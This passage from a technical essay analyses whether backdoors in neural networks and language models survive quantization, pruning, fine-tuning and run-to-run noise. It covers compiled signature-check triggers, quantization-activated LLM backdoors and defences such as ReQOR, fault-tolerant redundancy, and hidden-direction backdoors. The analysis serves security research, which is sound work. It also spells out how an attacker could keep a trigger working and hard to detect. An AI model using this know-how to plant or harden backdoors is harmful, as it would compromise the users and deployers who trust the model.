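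Counting failed tests instead of passed ones avoids these problems. A valid signature then gives a total of 0, and a single failure gives 1. Every format represents both numbers exactly, and larger totals may be rounded, but never to 0.

### How neighbouring weights affect rounding

Integer formats have evenly spaced values, so each group of weights needs a scale that converts the stored integers back to weights. A common choice, which *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) also assumes, is one scale per channel, meaning the incoming weights of one unit. The largest weight in the channel usually sets the scale. At 4 bits, with stored integers from −7 to 7, the rule is

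step = largest weight ÷ 7

rounded weight = step × round(weight ÷ step)

Suppose a gate has 11 weights of 1 and a threshold of 10.5, so that it turns on only when all 11 inputs are active. The effect of rounding depends on the largest weight in the same channel:

| Largest weight in the channel | A weight of 1 at 4 bits | Sum of all 11 | A weight of 1 at 8 bits | Sum of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
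| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 9.4 | 0.992 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 15.7 | 1.02 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.945 | 10.4 |

If no weight in the channel is larger than 1, the gate works exactly as before at both 4 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, the gate never turns on if the largest weight in the channel is 3, and it turns on with only eight active inputs if the largest is 10. If the largest is 15, the gate's own weights round to zero. At 8 bits they would round to zero only if the largest weight were above 254, but the gate already fails when it is 15, because 11 identical rounding errors add up to more than the margin.

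A circuit's weights are usually much larger than the host model's ordinary weights, so quantization is more likely to damage the ordinary weights. If the largest weight in a channel is 1, the 4-bit step is 0.143, and every weight in that channel below 0.071 in magnitude rounds to zero. The same problem can arise at 8 bits in the unit that combines the verifier's answer with the classifier's. If a valid signature adds 10 to the score through a single weight of 10, every weight in that channel below 0.039 rounds to zero. That includes most ordinary weights, and the user would probably notice the damage.

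Rounding can also repair a circuit. Suppose fine-tuning has shifted every weight in a gate's channel by about 0.003, enough to break a full-size hash. Rounding with a 4-bit step of about 0.143 sets the shifted zeros back to zero and gives all the weights near 1 the same value again, very close to 1. A user who quantizes the model could therefore reactivate a trigger that fine-tuning had broken.

### 4-bit formats, calibration and retraining

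This kind of repair is less likely with current 4-bit formats because most of them use a separate scale for each small block of weights. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 weights. NVFP4, which *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes as an enhanced version of MXFP4, uses blocks of 16. Only about one in 360 entries in Keccak's weight matrices is a real connection, so more than 90 per cent of blocks contain none. After fine-tuning, such a block holds only tiny unwanted weights. Its scale adjusts to fit them, so rounding keeps most of them.

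MXFP4 and NVFP4 both store each weight as an E2M1 number, whose magnitude can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, but their scales differ. MXFP4 scales are powers of two, so the format stores a weight of 1 exactly if every weight in the same block is below 16 in magnitude. NVFP4 stores each block's scale in E4M3 and adds an FP32 scale for the whole matrix. It stores a weight of 1 exactly if that is the largest weight in the matrix. Otherwise, rounding the block's scale can change the weight by up to about 6 per cent, and over 11 inputs these errors can add up to more than the margin.

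Popular programs for running language models on home computers use GGUF files, which often store weights in a family of formats called k-quants. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 million downloads of such models. The k-quant algorithm tries several scales for each block of 16 or 32 weights, keeps the one with the smallest error and then rounds the scales themselves. The restored weights may therefore be slightly wrong, even in a block that holds only 0, 1 and −1.

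Other methods use calibration data, a small sample of typical inputs. GPTQ rounds the weights so that each layer's outputs on the sample change as little as possible. The sample contains no valid signatures, so a verifier that ends in a ReLU outputs zero on all of it. The weight that connects the verifier to the rest of the network therefore has no effect on the calibration error. The published GPTQ code sets a weight to zero if its input is zero on the whole sample, which would disconnect the verifier and disable the backdoor. This rule would not apply to a verifier that ends in a smooth activation, because its output is never exactly zero. AWQ, another common method, protects the weights whose inputs are large on the sample, so it would not protect this connection either.

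Quantization-aware training uses rounded weights during training so that the network can adapt to them. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) notes that rounding without retraining works well for very large models but often works poorly for small ones. Distillation trains the rounded model to reproduce the original's outputs. Either method exposes a verifier to the risks of both rounding and fine-tuning. If the training data contains no valid signatures, the rounded model cannot relearn the check from it.

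### Pruning a circuit that never fires

Pruning the smallest weights does little harm to a circuit with weights of 1 and −1. It may even help by removing the small values that fine-tuning has added to the circuit's zero weights. A circuit whose weights have been shrunk to 0.025 to avoid notice is more vulnerable. If the model's weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, pruning starts to delete the circuit's weights after removing about four-fifths of the model's weights.

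Pruning by activity is more dangerous to the backdoor. It removes the units that are rarely or never active when the model runs on clean data. The verifier's final AND gate never fires on clean data, so it is among the first units removed, and the backdoor does not work without it.

Most gates inside the hash are active much more often, because ordinary inputs go through the same hash as signed ones. The exceptions are the gates that turn on only when nearly all the inputs of an XOR are 1. A full hash has 38,400 gates that turn on only when all 11 inputs are 1. Each one rarely fires, but about 19 of them fire every time a hash is computed, so removing them all would almost always give a wrong digest.

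Pruning by activity spares units that are active on every clean input. A backdoor circuit may contain such units, for example to supply fixed bits to the hash. The verifier's output unit could also be designed to stay on for clean inputs and turn off only for a valid signature. A method that looks for units whose output never changes on clean inputs would still find this output unit, and replacing it with a constant would disable the trigger without affecting any clean input.

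If the pruning method instead scores each unit by how much it affects the model's answers on clean data, every unit in the verifier scores zero, no matter how active it is.

### Differences between runs

Even with fixed weights, the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 disappears in the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

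A language model can give different results for the same request because the batch size varies. A server processes each request together with whatever others have arrived, and the software divides up long sums differently for small and large batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this changes the order of the additions. A common alternative explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines points out that a typical language model gives identical results when it runs the same batch of requests again.

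*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the effect of batch size on activations inside three language models. In bfloat16, the median change was 1.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 per cent for Gemma-3-4B. In FP16, it was 0.17 per cent for Llama and 0.13 per cent for Qwen. In FP32, Llama's and Qwen's activations did not change, and Gemma's changed by less than one part in a million.

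Small numerical differences can change a model's output when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), bfloat16 models always chose the most likely next token, yet their outputs differed between three types of GPU on 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the task. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in FP32.

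The order of addition does not affect an exact verification circuit, because whole numbers have the same total in any order as long as every partial sum stays within the format's exact range. The order can affect a circuit made of smooth units, whose outputs are only close to 0 and 1. If all 11 inputs of a Keccak gate change by 1 per cent in the same direction, the sum moves by 0.11, well within the margin of 1/2. The same change in all 256 inputs of a digest comparison moves the sum by 2.56, which makes the gate reject a valid signature. Independent changes of that size would move the sum by only about 0.16.

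The model might therefore reject a signature when the server is busy and accept it a minute later, so an attacker could try again. But if the signature has to cover text that the model generates, she may not be able to predict that text exactly, and one different word makes the signature invalid.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization-activated backdoors depend on rounding. They are dormant at full precision and become active when the user quantizes the model. Most such attacks on language models need no trigger in the input, because quantization is the trigger.

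Attacks triggered by quantization work because many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model. If the rounding step is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker first trains a harmful model and calculates the range within which each weight would still round to the same value. She then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. Anyone who tests this version finds it harmless, but quantizing it produces the same model as quantizing the harmful one.

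Researchers first demonstrated quantization-activated attacks on image classifiers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated a 2021 attack that requires both quantization and an input trigger. The backdoor was dormant at 32 bits, but at 8 bits more than 90 per cent of triggered images produced the attacker's output. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended these attacks to language models. It targeted three formats at once by keeping each weight within a range that left its quantized value unchanged in all three.

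*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) strengthened the attack by training the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested the older and newer attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, trying to make the model mention McDonald's. At full precision, it did not do so under either attack. After quantization, it mentioned McDonald's in 22 per cent of answers with the older attack and 76 per cent with the newer one, averaged over three formats.

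Exact intervals cannot be calculated in advance for k-quants because each scale depends on all the weights in its block, so Egashira and colleagues estimated them from the rounding errors. Their versions of Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in less than 1 per cent of answers at full precision and in 49 to 87 per cent after quantization, depending on the format. A single model targeting nine formats mentioned it in 24 to 86 per cent after quantization.

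Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, attacked two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The attack swapped the words for "friend" and "enemy", never at full precision but in up to 85 per cent of cases after quantization. The swap rate depended heavily on the format. When they prepared one of the models, NLLB, for 8-bit integers, the rate was 84 per cent in that format, 46 per cent in a 4-bit format called NF4 and 5 per cent in two other 4-bit formats.

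*Widening the Gap* introduced an attack in 2026 that uses the scale effect directly. The attacker adds a few very large weights so that quantization rounds chosen neighbouring weights to zero. This works against AWQ, GPTQ and other advanced quantization methods on which earlier attacks had failed. In the eight test configurations where the attack succeeded, Seo and colleagues measured an average success rate of zero at 16 bits and 68 per cent after quantization.

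Defences exploit how fragile the older attacks are. On Qwen2.5-3B, the intervals that Egashira and colleagues calculated for 8-bit rounding were only 0.0007 wide on average, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 pushes many weights out of their intervals. When Seo and colleagues added such noise before quantization, the older attacks' average success rates all fell to 11 per cent or less, but the rate for the large-weight attack was still 59 per cent.

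Seo and colleagues' defence, ReQOR, runs harmless prompts through the quantized model and compares each quantized layer with its full-precision version on the same inputs. It then adds a correction that restores the original behaviour in the directions where the two differ most. The fullest version of ReQOR cut the success rate of the large-weight attack to 0.33 per cent. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep these differences small on harmless prompts. ReQOR also assumes that the full-precision model is safe. If that model contained a backdoor with a working signature verifier, and quantization damaged the verifier, the correction could help repair it.

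Quantization-activated backdoors show that an attacker can plan for rounding even when someone else does it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that some attacks tamper with the rounding process itself, but the language-model attacks discussed here require only control of the weights before release. An attacker who wants a verification circuit to survive quantization faces a similar problem, and weights of 0, 1 and −1 make it easier because many formats can store them exactly.

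But these attacks use no secret key, and in most of them anyone who tests the quantized model can see the harmful behaviour. They also rely on learned behaviour, which tolerates errors that would break an exact check. In the attack on k-quants, the behaviour still appeared even though only about 80 per cent of the rounded weights kept their intended values. If a fifth of a hash circuit's 5.5 million connections were wrong, it would produce a useless digest.

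No published experiment appears to have quantized a compiled signature check and measured how many valid signatures it still accepts. Domunco and colleagues did not quantize or prune the hash circuits they compiled.

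## Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

An attacker who expects some gates to fail can add spare ones. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) showed how to build a dependable computer from gates that each fail at random. Later theorems established how unreliable the gates can be and how many extra gates the computer needs. Most of this theory assumes that gates fail independently, and changes to a model's weights often violate that assumption.

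### Majority voting with faulty gates

Suppose each gate outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, whatever its inputs are and whatever the other gates do. If a bit passes through a chain of n gates that should simply copy it, it comes out correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2

For ε = 0.005 and n = 146, the depth of the Keccak circuit, this probability is 62 per cent, not much better than a coin flip.

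Von Neumann's remedy was to carry several copies of each signal and restore them with majority gates, which output the value that at least two of their three inputs share. Suppose each input is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

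new p = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Repeated voting helps for some values of ε and not for others:

| Rounds of voting | Error rate, ε = 0.01 | Error rate, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.354 |
| Many | 0.0103 | 0.5 |

The threshold is ε = 1/6. An error rate of 1/2 means that the signal carries no information, and the formula leaves that rate unchanged. The formula's slope at that point is (3/2)(1 − 2ε), so if the error rate is slightly below 1/2, each round multiplies its distance from 1/2 by about that factor. The factor is greater than 1 only if ε is less than 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, every round brings the error rate closer to 1/2. If ε is less than 1/6, an error rate that starts below 1/2 settles at roughly ε + 3ε². It cannot fall below ε, because the last gate fails that often.

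### How much noise a formula can tolerate

The limit of 1/6 applies to preserving a bit. A useful circuit also has to combine different bits, and their errors add up. Von Neumann's first complete construction alternates computation with voting and works only if ε is below 0.0073.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is nevertheless the exact limit for formulas with three-input gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. If a function has enough variables, at least one must enter the formula L or more layers before the output. When the other variables are fixed so that the answer depends on this one, the formula has to carry a single bit through L noisy layers. No three-input gate does this better than a majority gate. If ε is 1/6 or more, the chance of a correct answer approaches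 1/2 as L grows.

Hajek and Weller's construction works for failure probabilities ε below 1/6, but only if every gate fails with exactly the same known probability. If ε is only an upper limit on the failure rate, the best guarantee they cite is for ε below 0.08415. The weaker guarantee is the relevant one for a damaged neural network, because its gates fail at many different rates.

Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that formulas made of two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, can tolerate noise up to exactly (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates more. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, found the limit for every odd number of inputs. It rises to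 0.233 for five inputs and 0.315 for eleven, because a majority vote is more reliable with more votes. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, calculates how many inputs are enough for a desired level of reliability.

The gates in a damaged Keccak circuit are far more reliable than any of these limits require. At a weight noise of σ = 0.05, where the hash almost always fails, a typical vulnerable gate fails about once in 20,000 uses. Redundancy could therefore make the circuit reliable in principle, but not if the circuit is built as a formula, which can't reuse intermediate results. Each bit at the end of a Keccak round depends on three XORs of 11 bits each, so each round of a formula multiplies the number of copies needed by 33. After 24 rounds that makes about 3 × 10³⁶ copies, so a practical circuit has to share its intermediate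 results.

### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's first construction has the same problem, because it triples the circuit for every layer of depth. A circuit with 146 layers would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁶⁹. He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and 0 if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

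Each NAND gate becomes N NAND gates, each reading one wire from each of the two input bundles. Two more layers of N gates then combine the output bundle with a shuffled copy of itself, which pushes the share of active wires back towards 0 or 1. The copy is shuffled to avoid pairing wires that branch from the same gate, since a fault in that gate would make both wrong.

Multiplexing works if ε is below 0.0107. Von Neumann calculated how often a bundle malfunctions when ε is 0.005:

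| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 2.8 in 10¹⁹ |

The same method gives the redundancy that Keccak would need at this error rate. A two-bit XOR takes four NAND gates. The mixing step of each round takes 3,200 XORs if the circuit computes the parity of each column once and reuses it. The row step takes seven NAND gates for each of the 1,600 bits. That makes 24,000 gates per round and 576,000 for the full hash. With ε = 0.005 and no redundancy, about 2,900 gates would fail during every hash.

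For the whole hash of 576,000 gates to fail at most 1 per cent of the time, each multiplexed gate can malfunction with probability at most 0.01/576,000, or about 1.7 in 100 million. Von Neumann's formula then requires bundles of N ≈ 8,000 wires. Each gate becomes 3N gates, so the circuit grows by a factor of about 24,000, to about 14 billion gates. Keccak's 1,600-bit state would occupy about 12.8 million wires, while the vectors in Llama-3.1-405B have 16,384 entries.

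Once the bundles are this large, a modest increase in their size greatly improves reliability. In von Neumann's example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, making the bundles 25 per cent larger made the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

### How much redundancy is unavoidable

The bundle size grows with the logarithm of the number of gates, so replacing L reliable gates takes on the order of L log L unreliable ones. For Keccak, the constant in front of the logarithm matters more than the logarithm. For a related problem, von Neumann guessed a bundle size of about 500 ln(N/p), where N is the number of steps and p is the allowed failure rate. With Keccak's numbers, the logarithm is only about 18.

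Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that many functions, in a certain sense almost all, need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy, however large the circuit. But almost all functions need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the input length, so the result does not show that a constant factor is enough for a function with a small circuit, such as Keccak.

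Some functions need the logarithmic factor. Dobrushin and Ortyukov announced this in 1977 for parity, the XOR of all n input bits. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis identified two questionable steps in the 1977 argument and gave a new proof. Both proofs treat part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires, each of which flips its bit with some probability δ. If an input bit enters the network on m wires, all m flip with probability δᵐ, and the network then misreads the bit. A single misread bit reverses the parity. The expected number of misread bits is at least nδᵐ, so keeping it from growing with n requires m to be at least about ln n / ln(1/δ). The network therefore needs on the order of n log n input wires.

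Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* extended the bound to every function with high sensitivity. A function has sensitivity s if some input has s bits that each change the output when flipped alone. Such a function needs on the order of s log s noisy gates. Each bit of a one-block SHA3-256 digest depends on at most 1,088 input bits, so s ln s is at most about 7,600. The ordinary Keccak circuit already has roughly 690,000 gates, so this bound does not rule out a reliable version that is only slightly larger.

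The type of gate also matters, especially for signature checks with a fixed number of layers. According to *Threshold circuits of bounded depth*, by Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, unreliable AND, OR and NOT gates can reliably compute only a narrow class of functions in a fixed number of layers, but unreliable threshold gates can compute everything that reliable ones can with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. A shallow signature check made of threshold gates can therefore be fault-tolerant and still shallow.

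### Error-correcting codes for noisy neurons

Von Neumann was also thinking about the brain. Warren McCulloch, who helped invent the threshold model of the neuron, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

In 1963, Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan replaced repetition with error-correcting codes, which protect a block of bits by adding a few check bits that depend on the whole block. In their design, each neuron computes part of the encoded output directly from encoded inputs and so helps protect several results. The overhead can then stay constant as reliability improves. But the neurons need more inputs, and Winograd and Cowan assumed that this doesn't make them fail more often. That assumption doesn't hold under weight noise, because each additional active input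 adds error to the sum.

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues studied neurons with continuous outputs in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022). Each output receives fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and each incoming connection may also fail. Averaging N copies of an output reduces the noise only to σ/√N, whereas voting on N copies of a bit makes errors exponentially rarer as N grows. They therefore used a code modelled on grid cells, which help mammals track their location.

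The grid code represents a number by its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 has remainders 1, 2 and 3, while 53 has remainders 2, 3 and 4. Neighbouring numbers differ in every cycle. To decode a noisy signal, the network measures how well each candidate number matches across all the cycles. The matches add up for the correct number and tend to cancel for the others.

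Zlokapa and colleagues proved that if σ and the connection failure rate are below certain positive limits, such a network can compute any N-gate formula with error probability at most ε, using on the order of N log(N/ε) noisy neurons. They confirmed the predicted growth by simulating a network that multiplied two-bit numbers. With ten cycles and 3,000 repetitions, the code tolerated noise of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 0.7. They estimated both at about 0.5 for real neurons. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares this transition from faulty to reliable computation with the error thresholds of quantum computers.

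The theorem does not cover weight noise, because it assumes new, independent noise on each neuron's output. A circuit of true threshold gates also needs such a code less, since its outputs are already exact bits.

### Static errors

Fine-tuning, quantization and weight noise leave static errors in a stored model, while the theory mostly treats transient faults. This makes no difference for a single run of a circuit that uses each gate once, provided the weight errors in different gates are independent, because the gates then fail independently, as they would with transient faults. Gacs, in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, expected many techniques for transient faults to work for permanent ones too.

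Transient and static errors have different effects over many runs, because resubmitting a rejected input helps only when the errors are transient. When they are static, some copies of the model may accept every valid signature while others reject many. But if the failure rate averages 1 per cent across copies, at most one copy in ten can reject more than 10 per cent of valid signatures.

Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, since a gate's reliability may depend on its inputs and differ from gate to gate. Weight noise causes both kinds of variation. A majority gate has only three inputs, so at σ = 0.05 it almost never fails, while an 11-input gate fails about once in 800 uses when all its inputs are on. Majority gates can therefore be treated as perfect voters, and three copies of each XOR with a single vote are enough, without bundles of thousands of wires.

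Averaging is an alternative to voting. The circuit contains two copies of every gate, and each gate reads both copies of its inputs and has twice the threshold. The margin doubles, but the independent errors grow only by a factor of √2. This is equivalent to dividing σ by √2, consistent with the σ/√N rule.

The table applies the earlier formula for gate failures to both methods. It assumes true threshold gates and independent errors.

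| Keccak circuit | Approximate number of gates | Correct hash, σ = 0.05 on the circuit's own connections | Correct hash, σ = 0.0013 on every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 690,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| Three copies of each XOR, then a vote | 1,650,000 | 99% | 0.01% |
| Two copies of every gate, averaged | 1,380,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Voting makes the circuit worse when noise also affects the zero weights. Three copies in the same layer triple the number of active units that add error to each gate. The gates then fail too often for the vote to compensate. Averaging also adds active units, but it widens the margin.

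### Errors that every copy shares

Quantization changes identical copies in the same way. In the 4-bit example, rounding lowers an 11-input gate's total to 9.4, which is below its threshold. Every copy whose channel has the same scale fails on the same input, so the vote is unanimous but wrong. Averaging does not help either, because the average of equal errors is the same error. The three-copy network of Goldwasser and colleagues has the same weakness.

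Redundancy protects against rounding only if the copies' errors differ, for example because the copies compute the same function with different weights. This offers some protection against a quantization format that the attacker did not anticipate. If she knows the format in advance, she can test a single copy in that format instead.

Fine-tuning can also produce errors shared by all copies of a gate, and even a few of these cancel most of the benefit of voting. Without redundancy, a hash at σ = 0.05 has about 5.9 wrong gates on average. Tripling the XORs reduces the expected number of wrong results to 0.014 if the errors are independent. If 1 per cent of the errors are shared, they add 0.059, four times the 0.014 from independent errors. If 10 per cent are shared, the chance of a correct hash drops to about 55 per cent. More copies would not help, because the shared errors would affect them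 too.

Some theorems do not require gates to fail independently. In Gál's model, an adversary chooses a small constant fraction of the gates in every layer and makes them fail. The circuit only has to compute a "loose version" of the function, which relaxes the correctness requirement on inputs close to others with a different answer. This guarantee suits a signature check poorly, because changing a single bit of a valid signature normally makes it invalid.

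*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* preserves the exact function but restricts how gates can fail. A faulty gate must output one of its own inputs, so it can be wrong only when its inputs disagree. The paper converts a formula of depth d with two-input gates into one of depth 4d + 10e that tolerates up to e faulty AND gates and e faulty OR gates on every path from input to output, wherever the adversary puts them. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma used the same kind of fault in *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* to design circuits that survive worst-case failures.

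Weight changes can cause faults that this model excludes. For example, weight decay can weaken an AND gate until it outputs 0 even when both inputs are 1. The conversion also makes the formula much larger. A formula of depth 10 that has to tolerate two faults of each kind per path becomes 60 layers deep, and a complete formula of that depth has about 10¹⁸ gates.

No construction can protect a circuit from an adversary who can destroy its output gate. A multiplexed circuit has no single output gate because it carries its answer on a bundle of wires. A classifier can use the bundle directly by adding all the wires to its score. If a full bundle adds 10 points, one with 7 per cent of its wires wrong still adds 9.3. This protects only against accidental damage, because a defender who has found the bundle can cut all of it.

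### Size and visibility

Redundancy also makes a circuit easier to find. Multiplexing would fill a network with groups of thousands of units that are almost always on or off together. Even two or three copies would have nearly identical incoming weights, so an inspector could find them by comparing the rows of each weight matrix, without knowing anything about hash functions. Copies that differ would be harder to match, but they would still take up space in the network.

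In principle, an attacker can add redundancy without losing white-box undetectability. Making a circuit fault-tolerant is efficient and needs no secret key, so an obfuscated backdoored network stays indistinguishable from an obfuscated clean one converted in the same way. The attacker has to add the redundancy after the obfuscation, since the obfuscated gates are the ones that will fail. She also has to protect the whole network, including the classifier, because protecting only the signature check would reveal where it is. At an error rate of 0.005 per gate, von Neumann's method would make an already enormous network tens of thousands of times larger. The proof would establish only that this network is indistinguishable from clean networks enlarged in the same way, and a user might well find any network built like that suspicious.

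## Backdoors hidden as a direction in the weights

The secret in a hidden-direction backdoor is a direction concealed in the weights. The trigger moves the input, or the network's internal representation of it, along that direction. Many units each respond a little and the network adds up their responses, so an error in one unit hardly affects the total. In a hash circuit, by contrast, a single wrong gate can cause a failure because the gates after it depend on its output.

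### Turning every cosine by half a turn

Goldwasser and colleagues built their main white-box undetectable backdoor in a network of random Fourier features, an established design with one hidden layer of cosine units. Each unit has a weight vector g, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a random offset b between 0 and 1. On an input x it outputs

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g · x is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Nobody trains this layer. The trainer learns only the output weights, which combine the cosines into a score, and the classifier answers yes or no according to the score's sign.

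The attacker picks a secret vector ω and draws the weight vectors g so that every product g · ω lies almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To use the backdoor, she adds ω to the input. In a unit whose product is 3.5, this shifts the cosine's angle by three full turns, which have no effect, and a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every unit changes sign, so the score does too. Because the products are not exactly halfway between whole numbers, the proof also assumes that no input's score is extremely close to zero.

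The weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to ω, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1/|ω| apart, where |ω| is the length of ω. Anyone who knows ω can see them at once. Without ω, distinguishing these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, provided ω is long enough. The proof requires |ω| to be at least 2√k, where k is the number of nonzero coordinates in ω.

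The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and then trains honestly. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

### How much noise the flip survives

Suppose a user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every hidden weight. The product g · ω then shifts by a random amount δ with standard deviation σ|ω|, and the trigger turns the angle by half a turn plus 2πδ. Positive and negative shifts are equally likely, so the sine terms cancel on average, and the average flip shrinks by the mean of cos(2πδ), which is

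exp(−2π²σ²|ω|²)

The quantity σ|ω| is the size of the noise relative to the distance between layers. Noise on the offsets does not harm the backdoor, because it changes the angle by the same amount with and without the trigger.

The errors of different units partly cancel in the score. If the vector of output weights has length 1, as Goldwasser and colleagues assume, an imperfect flip with factor r turns a score S into about −rS, plus a random error with standard deviation √((1 − r²)/2). This holds if the secret is roughly perpendicular to the input and the angles are evenly spread.

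| σ × length of ω | Average flip, r | Answer flips if S = 1 | Answer flips if S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 98% | Almost always |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 50% | 52% |

A success rate of 50 per cent is no better than on a clean network, where adding ω gives every cosine an unrelated angle and so makes the new answer random. Any step of length 1/2 has this effect, because the outputs before and after it have a correlation of only 0.007. The secret ω is at least four times as long. This may explain why an outsider can do better than the key holder, as Bogdanov and colleagues observed.

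The length of the secret also makes the backdoor fragile. With 25 nonzero coordinates, ω has a length of 10, and noise of 0.05 on weights of typical size 1 disables the trigger. With 400 coordinates, closer to the dimensions used in lattice cryptography, noise of 0.0125 is enough. Noise of σ = 0.05 can leave the classifier itself almost intact. For an input of length 1, the cosines still agree 95 per cent with their original values. An attacker who wants a harder lattice problem has to put the layers closer together, so smaller errors blur them.

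Other edits have similar effects on a secret of length 10:

- Rounding to 8 bits, if the largest weight in each row is about 4, leaves an average flip of 0.85. Rounding to 4 bits destroys it.
- Pruning the smallest 6 per cent of the individual weights does about as much damage as noise of 0.01.
- Weight decay that shrinks the weights by 1 per cent moves a typical product by 0.1, which again leaves 0.82. A 5 per cent shrinkage removes the flip.

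The backdoor survives even if a user retrains the output weights from scratch or deletes whole hidden units. If the trigger changes the sign of every cosine, it also changes the sign of any weighted sum of them, so it still reverses every answer. A trainable constant in the output would make the backdoor less robust, because the trigger doesn't reverse the constant.

### A direction with extra variance

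The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the cosines with ReLUs. The network averages the outputs of its hidden units and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. In a clean network, the weight vectors are standard Gaussian, so their variance is 1 in every direction. The attacker picks a secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with few nonzero coordinates, and raises the variance along it to 1 + θ, leaving it at 1 in every perpendicular direction.

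To trigger the backdoor, she adds λν to the input. The larger the variance of a unit's weighted sum, the larger the ReLU's average output, which is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. For an input of length 1 perpendicular to ν, the variance rises from 1 to

1 + λ²(1 + θ)

With λ = 1 and θ = 1, the average output rises from 0.40 to 0.69. A ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones. The trigger can only change the answer from no to yes.

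Much of this rise does not depend on the secret key. In a clean network, adding any perpendicular vector of length 1 raises the average to 0.56 because the input is longer. The key helps the attacker only if the threshold lies between 0.56 and 0.69, or if the attacker needs a smaller change than an outsider would. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a demonstration and did not try to optimise it.

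Finding ν is an instance of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors has extra variance along some unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. In planted clique, each pair of nodes in a random graph is connected with probability 1/2, except that the nodes in a small hidden group are all connected to each other. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, no known efficient algorithm can reliably detect it.

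Noise with variance s² raises the variance in every direction by s². Relative to the new background of 1 + s², the spike ratio falls from θ to

θ/(1 + s²)

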